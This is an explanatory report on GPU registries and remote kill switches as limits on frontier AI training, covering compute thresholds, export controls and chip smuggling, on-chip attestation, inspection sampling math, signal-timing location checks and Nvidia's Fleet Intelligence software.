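# GPU ID Registries and Remote Kill Switches as Limits on Frontier AI Training

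## Why AI chips are a point of control

A chip registry and a kill switch are two proposed tools for limiting who can train the most powerful AI models. The registry would keep track of which AI chips exist, who holds each one and where it is. A kill switch is any way for a party other than the owner to stop a chip from working. Proponents pair them because officials can do little about a missing chip unless they can disable it, and they need the registry to know which chips to disable. As of December 2026, companies and governments are introducing checks on chip locations, while remote disabling exists mainly as published designs. The case for both tools depends on AI development's heavy reliance on one kind of hardware.

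### Chips and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. It does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few varied instructions at a time. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the leading examples. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia's H100, the Hopper chip that most comparisons use as their unit, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022.

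Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits its training data. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

Converting between the two takes only a little arithmetic. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Doubling the precision to 16 bits roughly halves the speed, which leaves a peak near 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that this one averages 40 percent of its peak over a run of 100 days:

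- 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second
- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP per chip
- 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. One chip would need nearly 8,000 years, so developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, link thousands of chips. Each chip works on a share of the model or the data and continually exchanges results with the others over very fast connections. A longer run needs fewer chips, but Epoch AI expects, on economic grounds, that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. A nine-month run of this size would still need almost 11,000 chips.

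The largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is that of the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the same conversion, that is 145,000 chips for 100 days. Larger runs have probably happened since: Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and for the amount of it that a project uses.)

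Chips have improved too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. Each TPU averaged the capacity of about two and a half H100s, so fewer than 12,000 of them could do the 10^26 FLOP run. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site trained one model at 40 percent utilization, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

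### Why regulators look at compute

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to regulate any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) made the fullest early argument for choosing compute. It argued that large-scale compute can be detected, withheld from particular users and measured, and that very few companies supply it.

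Detectable means that outsiders can notice a big training site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data center in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The biggest American sites are far more conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest at about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800.

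Clusters near the lower end of frontier training are harder to detect by their power use. At about 1,000 watts each, 29,000 chips draw some 29 megawatts. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

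AI chips are excludable, meaning that somebody can withhold them. Datasets, algorithms and published models are harder to withhold because anyone with a copy can share it almost for free and still have it. A chip can be in only one place at a time, whoever controls it there decides who uses it, and making another requires a factory that almost nobody has.

Lawmakers can set limits on compute because it is measurable: engineers rate every chip by its operations per second, memory and connection speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or about 2,900 of the chips above running for 100 days. A 2023 US executive order also tied reporting duties to compute, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Developers report the figures in such schemes themselves, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the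 United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check them. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP.

The concentrated supply chain may be the strongest argument for treating AI chips as a point of control. Epoch AI attributes over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025 to chips designed by Nvidia. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC to manufacture their chips, and TSMC does most of its production in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips use, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come through a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of the 2025 total.

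A rule that bound a handful of companies would thus cover most of the world's new AI chips, and it could leave ordinary electronics alone. The report estimates that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute whose researchers helped write the report.

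Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium because both are hard-to-produce inputs to long, expensive and observable processes. Chips should be easier to control by the number of suppliers, since some steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are not used up the way reactor fuel is. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. An export official decides only once, at the sale, but the chips stay useful for years and can change hands.

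### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has used the excludability of AI chips since October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules and extended license requirements to dozens of countries that officials suspected of passing chips on.

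The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It relented in July, and China then limited H20 imports itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell the more powerful H200 to China. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its US sales volume, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

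Chinese companies can also rent chips located in other countries. An interim rule of November 16, 2026 targets that route, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil as countries to which shipments would newly need licenses. Congress may go further by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add the ban to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

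Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the estimate allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Many of the underlying cases are allegations that no court has tested, including the largest, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In raw computing power, 660,000 H100s could carry out about 23 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, although chips scattered among many buyers do not form a training cluster.

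Smugglers use simple methods. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 chips. The smuggler installed them in a local data center for the inspectors to see, then shipped them to China. Investigators can take years to expose a shell company that took days and a few thousand dollars to set up. The paper attributes the problem to a lack of information, because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has the chips once they have left the country. A registry is meant to supply that information.

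### Security features already on the chip

Both tools would build on features that chipmakers developed for other reasons. One of these features protects firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads at startup and that controls its functions. Anyone who can replace the firmware can change how the chip behaves, so the manufacturer signs each release with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key, or a short fingerprint of it, where nobody can rewrite it. When the chip powers on, a small permanent program checks the signature, and the chip loads the firmware only if the signature is valid.

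One-time fuses supply some of that unchangeable storage. Each fuse is a microscopic element in the silicon that records one bit when a pulse of current permanently alters it. Manufacturers can use fuses to store fingerprints of cryptographic keys and to count firmware versions. After an update fixes a security flaw, the chip burns another fuse and then rejects older firmware, so an owner cannot reinstall the flawed version. CNAS noted in 2024 that Nvidia's data-center GPUs already had firmware verification and this kind of rollback protection.

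A chipmaker can also build a unique secret key into each chip and record the matching public key in a signed certificate. A device ID tied to this key is hard to fake because an impostor would have to extract the secret key from the silicon, whereas a serial number is easy to print on a different board.

A chip can use that key for attestation, which means producing a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. The checker sends the chip a nonce, a number used only once. The chip computes a fingerprint of its loaded firmware, signs the fingerprint and the nonce with its secret key, and returns the result. The checker tests the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. Because each nonce is new, a recording of an earlier answer would fail the check. A valid report establishes which chip replied and what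 firmware it had loaded, but not who owns the chip or what country it is in.

Nvidia's H100 supports attestation, chiefly so that customers who rent chips can confirm that nobody has compromised the chips. The owner of rented chips usually wants this protection to work, but a smuggler would want it to fail and would have physical access to the chip. CNAS cautions that commercial versions of these features are not normally designed to resist a well-funded attacker with that access.

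### Where the proposals came from

Both ideas were outlined in 2023 and early 2024. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chip firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, so that inspectors could later check it against the developer's account of the training run. A developer with a secret stock of chips could evade these inspections, so the scheme also required authorities to track chips through the supply chain.

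In October 2023 the Commerce Department invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt from some export controls. Two reports followed in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlined a security module that would block a chip if it lacked valid firmware or, where regulators required one, a current operating license (a signed, limited permission to run). The report estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and said that the scheme would need a way to track who owns the chips. In the other report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND directly addressed the question of exemptions. According to Ansari, they observed that the H100 already counts its own operations, and that added circuitry could cap the count at a limit set by a license.

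In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues included both an international chip registry and remote enforcement through the chips themselves in a list of twelve possible interventions. They warned that poorly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. In April 2026, Ansari still ranked enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms in the survey.

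## What a chip registry would record

In 2023, an essay in the magazine Asterisk described a simple chip registry. Manufacturers already put a unique number on each advanced AI chip, so somebody could list those numbers with their owners and update the list whenever a chip changed owners, broke or went out of use. Similar records exist for cars, company shares and nuclear material. Keeping the list accurate is harder than setting it up, because it would rely on reports from the people with the most reason to hide their chips.

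A registry has to show where chips are now. Every chipmaker has a sales ledger, but it usually ends with the maker's own customers. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, and most of those chips presumably appear in some seller's books. US rules already call for some sales reports. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters may ship AI chips without a license to certain American-owned customers in Malaysia and four other countries if they report the transactions. These reports show only where the chips went first.

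A seller or cloud company uses a customer identity check to establish, at one point in time, who the customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the computing is for. A registry depends on these checks to record the right names, but they don't make anyone responsible for knowing where the chip is a year later.

A chip registry can show that a company holds 50,000 chips, but not whether they are training one large model or running thousands of small jobs. The *Asterisk* essay proposed a registry of AI models or training runs as a separate step, in which developers would declare a large training run in advance and describe their safety tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also separates the chip registry from a registry of data centers, which might list every site that draws more than a megawatt, roughly the power needed for 1,000 H100s.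 It rates both the chip and data center registries as highly feasible within a year.

### One chip from factory to scrap

The record begins at the factory, where a company such as TSMC makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that monitors count the output there, since fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips at the time. Other plants then cut the wafers and package the chips. Because there are more of these plants, each shipment needs a secure handover, and whoever last held a missing wafer is responsible for it. Once a chip works, its designer, such as Nvidia, can enter its device ID, model and performance in the registry.

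At the first sale, the seller reports the buyer and the buyer confirms receipt. Without that confirmation, a seller could name a customer who never received anything. The buyer should also declare its real owners, or a smuggler's shell company would pass as an ordinary customer. Server makers and resellers count as buyers too, so a chip may have three or four holders before it is first used.

When the chip reaches a data center, the operator reports the chip's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assigns this duty to owners and operators, and calls for the recorded owner and location to be updated with every later sale.

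Ordinary sales records fail when chips are resold. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes that sellers tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about secondhand sales and about lost or destroyed chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a reason to comply, which is that the latest holder in the record is responsible if a chip turns up where it should not be. A company that sells 500 chips and forgets to report the sale remains responsible for them, and it also has a motive to find out who the buyer is.

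A registry would need two entries when a broken chip is replaced, one for the chip returned to the manufacturer and one for the replacement, which has a different device ID. If nobody records the swap, an inspector will find one chip missing and another that is not listed at that site. In a large data center, routine failures could produce enough of these harmless mismatches to hide a few deliberate ones.

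The last entry is destruction, which is easy to falsify because a chip reported as scrap can keep working somewhere else. A registry could ask for the remains. It could also investigate any report that a large batch was destroyed, since most owners would rather sell old AI chips.

### Ways of identifying a chip

Each entry has to match one piece of silicon, and the available methods differ in how much work they make for a forger.

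A printed serial number offers almost no protection against copying, since anyone can engrave it on another board. It still helps an honest operator count stock, and the *Asterisk* essay describes manufacturers' numbers as relatively hard to remove.

A stored device ID is a number that software can read from the chip. If the manufacturer wrote it in one-time fuses, the owner cannot change it on that chip. But the number is not secret, so anyone who has read it once can program another device to report the same number. A stored ID is therefore fairly good evidence when inspectors read it from the chip with their own equipment, but poor evidence when it reaches them through the owner's computer.

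A secret key fused into the chip at manufacture is much harder to copy, because the chip can sign an inspector's nonce (a number used only once) without the key leaving the silicon. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains keys of this kind. A forger might still recover a key by measuring small changes in the chip's power use or timing while it computes, an attack that Shavit lists among the threats designers must guard against. The forger could then load the same key into any number of fakes.

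A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns some of the microscopic manufacturing differences that make every chip unique into a number, without storing a key. To copy the circuit, a forger would have to reproduce those differences, which even the original factory cannot do on purpose. Sastry and colleagues offered the method as a preliminary idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and Ansari reports that its security and feasibility for this purpose need more research.

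For a registry that starts soon, fused keys seem the practical choice. The key should be on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits, or a forger could move it to another board. A smuggled chip can respond to an ID check over the internet just as a legally held one can, so even with a perfect ID, a visit or a signal-timing check has to establish where the chip is.

### The main proposals

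Shavit's version, the chip-owner directory, is meant to make inspections possible. An inspector cannot draw a fair sample of a company's chips without knowing which chips the company has. Shavit argues that one country could not monitor the supply chain alone and proposes that a consortium of governments do it. Both inspectors and chip owners would have to trust the consortium's directory. Video cameras on key factory machines could guard against unreported production. Inspectors could also check for unlisted chips in data centers they had found by other means.

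Sastry and colleagues want a registry so that policymakers know how much compute each company and country holds. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would use the registry to assign liability for missing chips. Belfield, a coauthor, later described a minimum version in which only six companies report: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and tracking of individual chips could follow.

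In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis considered what the United States could do alone. It expected a US scheme to combine registration by manufacturers with reports of transfers. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so officials would need to deal with only two or three companies. That count leaves out firms such as Google, whose chips are designed mainly for their own data centers and now make up a substantial part of the world's capacity. Belfield's six include Google's parent company but omit AMD, although reports from TSMC would cover AMD's chips because TSMC makes them. Neither list includes Huawei.

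Requiring reports of transfers looked much harder. Convergence Analysis found US precedents for making American companies report transfers of military goods, but none for demanding reports of a sale between two foreign companies. The government could expand the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and cut off any firm that refused to report. Convergence Analysis expected allies to resist this. It also concluded that a president could order BIS to create a registry, but that the bureau was severely underfunded and normally only Congress could give it more money.

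A registry could also pay owners to report. For example, the manufacturer could deposit 5 percent of a chip's price when the chip is registered, and the registry could pay that money to the current owner in five yearly installments. For a $34,000 H100, anyone who could prove possession would receive $340 a year. If nobody claimed an installment, the registry's staff would know which chip to look for. The payment is probably too small to tempt a smuggler, but it might keep honest owners from neglecting their entries. A deposit would also be easier to start than a treaty because it would need only the manufacturers' cooperation.

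*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats registries as part of a system for halting large training runs. Factories would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global supply registry. A separate chain-of-custody record would track each finished chip and list its owner, location and declared use. Software could flag anomalies, such as a chip that belongs to one laboratory but reports activity from another region.

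One proposal for the supply registry is blockchain-based serialization, in which several parties hold copies of the ledger. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. This could be valuable if rival governments had to rely on the same list, but it doesn't protect against entries that were false from the start.

Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The rating covers the technology, not the separate problems of BIS's budget and foreign sales. Inspections have to make up for whatever owners fail to report.

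### How many chips inspectors need to check

Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 of them, or 5 percent. An inspector picks one entry at random and asks to see the chip. The chance that it is there is 0.95. For 60 random picks, the chance that every chip is there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

- 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046
- 1 − 0.046 ≈ 0.954

Sixty checks therefore find at least one gap about 95 percent of the time. The size of the fleet hardly matters, and 60 checks would do almost as well against a declaration of a million chips. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

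| Share of declared chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

Frontier training takes so many chips that diverting them from a single owner is easier to detect. If an owner of 100,000 H100s diverted the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, nine random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But if the 29,000 came from many owners, spread across the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, the same chance of detection would require about 2,100 checks. Chips may also be missing even when every check succeeds. If 1 percent were gone, 60 random checks would fail to reveal it more than half the time.

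All of this assumes that every declared chip is equally likely to be selected and that the owner cannot learn the selection in time to react. An owner who knows which 60 chips the inspector will ask for can make sure those 60 are in place, which reduces the chance of discovery from 95 percent to zero. If an owner with partial knowledge can steer the inspector toward halls where only 1 percent of the chips are missing, 60 checks find a gap about 45 percent of the time.

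Sampling chips by convenience causes a similar loss even when nobody interferes. Suppose each server holds eight chips and smugglers take whole servers. An inspector who picks eight servers and checks all 64 chips has in effect made only eight random picks, so the chance of finding that chips are missing is 34 percent.

Owners who know the date of an audit can also move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the pending US bill calls for "periodic" on-site audits but does not require random ones.

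Shavit extends the calculation from missing chips to forbidden training runs. The inspector first confirms that a chip's serial number matches the one requested, then reads the chip's record of saved model snapshots and looks for physical tampering. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to check is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

Here s is the number of checks in each monitoring period of Tm days, p is the desired chance of detection, and C is the number of chips the owner has. H is the limit on a run's size in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H ÷ aT is then the smallest number of chips that could have done the work, and H ÷ aTC is their share of the fleet. The term with e is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period, at an average of f snapshots a day. If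 that chance is 1 and the monitoring period is as long as the run, the formula reduces to the one behind the table.

A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation, so the formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. For a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 60 checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days. A limit near 10^25 FLOP would require about 770 checks a year.

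Catching a run near 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take much more work. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the number of checks.

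Export enforcement is nowhere near that scale. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald estimates that a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen AI chip within six months would require about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, with more frequent visits to bigger sites. That is 840 inspections a year, more than half the number of end-use checks BIS makes now, but they would cost only about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price.

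Grunewald would require importers to hire private auditors, accredited by BIS, to do the work. Because importers would be paying them, the auditors would have some reason to be lenient, so the reliability of the audits would depend heavily on whether BIS used its power to approve audit plans and penalize auditors who failed to carry them out. Remote inspection by video would be cheaper, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that owners could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI.

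### Hard cases

The registry's largest gap at first would be chips sold before it began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible for governments to find. The total has since grown to many millions. A registry could start from manufacturers' sales records and ask owners to declare their chips, but smugglers and their customers would not comply. Inspectors could then never rule out a training run within the capacity of the hidden chips. Smugglers have already brought perhaps 660,000 H100 equivalents into China, which could be enough for runs well above 10^26 FLOP. The problem should shrink as newer chips outclass the old ones, though chips from 2026 may still be useful for frontier training in 2030.

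Consumer GPUs do the same arithmetic as AI chips, but Shavit leaves them out because the connections between them are slower. Using ordinary machines for a large run is also expensive. According to the 2023 *Asterisk* essay, training GPT-3, a 2020 model, would take 10,000 laptops running for a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, while AI chips could do the job for less than $1 million. Listing every gaming computer would burden millions of people for little gain. If a chip is sold for both gaming and AI, a registry could stop tracking it once it went to a small buyer, but then a dealer might split a large order among many invented customers. Auditors would need to watch the dealers that sold the most chips to small buyers.

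A developer might instead spread registered AI chips over many sites that are each too small to attract attention. A registry should counter this because it totals an owner's chips across all sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds registries especially effective against this tactic, provided that owners must report possession, transfer and decommissioning. Evaders would then need large numbers of smuggled or secretly manufactured chips.

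Renting exposes a bigger weakness, because a cloud company can rent its chips to a different customer every hour while the owner in the registry stays the same. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips deals with the customers directly. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A registry could show how many chips the data center has, but to learn who is using them, officials would still need the operator's customer records or a rule that made cloud companies report large rentals.

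BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies that show inspectors non-functional replica servers and send the real chips elsewhere. A printed serial number would not expose the replicas, but a fused key would, because a non-functional board cannot sign a nonce. An inspector who asks for particular device IDs can also prevent an owner from presenting the same chips at two sites. But the owner can ship genuine chips abroad the day after passing an inspection, so inspections have to be repeated.

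Some chips may never enter the registry. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips," after unregistered guns. They consider secret production unlikely because factories that can make competitive AI chips are so hard to build. If an existing factory concealed part of its output, instruments on its machines or unexplained purchases of materials could reveal this. These arguments are convincing for a criminal group or an ordinary company, but weaker for a government with its own chipmakers. Huawei's chips, for example, would be outside the registry without any need for secrecy unless China joined.

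### Objections to collecting the data

Privacy is the easiest objection to answer. Sastry and colleagues ask whose privacy a registry would infringe and whether small consumers could be exempt. They suggest tracking only certain chips, or only large quantities, and note that US businesses already have to report cash payments above $10,000. Belfield makes the same argument in Flaherty's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, calling an advanced AI chip a "rare and powerful" commodity. Because these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, most go to data-center operators, so exempting individuals would leave few of them unregistered.

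Commercial secrets are harder to protect. A company's chip holdings show rivals roughly how large a model it can train, and a list of everyone's holdings would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports of compute use would make a regulator a target for companies and governments, and that even an employee who left the regulator for a competing firm could take valuable knowledge along. Belfield suggests that governments share only limited, aggregated information about data centers.

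If the registry were secret, outsiders could not correct its errors. If it were public, a journalist or a competitor might notice that the office of a company with 5,000 registered chips was empty. Publishing company totals but keeping exact sites and device IDs confidential might be a workable compromise, although companies want to hide the totals too.

The remaining objection is abuse of power. Convergence Analysis expects a registry to do little harm to innovation because it restricts nobody by itself, but acknowledges that it would make restrictions easier, including limits on how much compute an organization may have. An authority would also need a list of who holds every chip to withhold operating licenses from particular owners. Before any government sets up a registry, Sastry and colleagues want an answer to how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information. Their exemption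 for small owners would protect individuals, but not a company or country in a dispute with whoever kept the list.

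## Checking where registered chips are

A registry entry lists a chip at a particular site, and someone has to check that the chip is there. Grunewald's estimate for export audits works out to about $3,000 a visit, so inspectors can check only a sample of the chips. A server that exchanges messages with the chips can check every entry daily for very little money. Nvidia already sells chips that support such a check and has begun to require it of some foreign customers. Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for AI chips that leave the United States.

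### How signal timing works

The obvious ways to locate a chip are easy to fake. An internet address shows only where traffic seems to come from, and an owner can route traffic through another country. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data center, and a small transmitter beside the receiver can imitate the satellites' signals.

Signal timing relies on a physical limit, which is that no message travels faster than light. One check has four steps:

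1. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature matches the registered device ID.
4. The server converts the round-trip time t into a maximum distance, c × t ÷ 2, where c is the speed of light. It divides by two because the message had to go out and come back.

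Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) means the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. In glass fiber, light moves at about two-thirds that speed, which lowers the maximum to about 1,000 km.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
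| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

Nobody can beat the speed-of-light figures. The fiber figures are more realistic for a chip on the ordinary internet, but an owner with a chain of radio relays could beat them, because radio waves travel through air at almost the speed of light.

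Suppose a registry lists a chip in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 km away, and even light would need 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, and ordinary network equipment can add that much delay.

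Cables don't run in straight lines and routers delay messages, so most chips look farther away than they are. Because congestion can only add delay, the server can repeat the challenge a hundred times and keep only the fastest reply.

Signing takes time too. If a chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign and the server counts that as travel time, the maximum distance is 750 km too high. The server could subtract only the time that the fastest possible chip of that type would need to sign. If it subtracted more, a chip that signed faster than the server assumed would look nearer than it was.

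With several landmarks, each reply places the chip within a circle around one server, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap. A worldwide network would not need many servers, since a hundred well-placed ones could probably put nearly every data center within 1,000 km of a server. A circle with that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometers, and the world's land covers about 149 million, which equals about 48 circles. The estimate of a hundred allows for circles that overlap or partly cover the sea.

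### What an owner can fake

An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer without answering before the challenge arrives, which would require knowing the nonce in advance. A company that moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen could leave a relay in Singapore to receive the challenges, but each challenge would still have to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign, and the signature would have to travel back.

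If a company extracted a chip's secret key and loaded it into a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer could answer the location check in time while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. Signal timing is therefore only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key. Giving each chip a separate key makes this fraud more laborious, since the smuggler who shipped 2,400 chips out of Malaysia would have had to extract 2,400 keys.

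It is much easier to unplug the chips and stop answering location checks. The registry's staff would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chips had gone. That is still a large improvement on investigations that take years, because the responses stop on the day the chips leave.

But chips can also reply slowly or not at all for innocent reasons. If repairs and network faults kept one chip in a thousand from replying on a given day, the owner of 100,000 chips would have 100 failures to explain. A workable rule has to allow some time for repairs before an inspector visits, and a smuggler can use that time too.

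How often the server checks a chip's location matters more than whether the owner expects the check. An owner can bring chips back for a yearly audit, but nobody can fly a rack of servers from China to Singapore and back between checks a few hours apart.

A registry entry also names the chip's holder, which timing cannot confirm, so visits are still necessary. Timing cannot distinguish between two warehouses in the same city, so a chip could move from its registered owner to a neighbor and still pass every check.

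### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

By late 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The update would use the chips' confidential computing features, which include attestation and protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. TechRound describes the method as timing checks between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. Blackwell chips would get the update first because their attestation features are newer than those of the Hopper and Ampere generations.

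Nvidia described the software publicly in December 2025, mainly as a tool for running large numbers of GPUs. Customers install a small program that monitors the health of their chips and sends the readings to a dashboard on Nvidia's platform. There, a customer can see the whole fleet or one "compute zone," a group of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. An auditor could not confirm a machine's current location from its zone alone, because the machine could have moved after enrollment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed to a more basic weakness, which is that the software was voluntary and smugglers would not install it. Nvidia also told CNBC, in a statement carried by Vietnam Star, that nobody could use the software to disable a chip.

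By May 2026 the service was called Fleet Intelligence and was free to all customers with Hopper, Blackwell or Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It also checked the chips' integrity.

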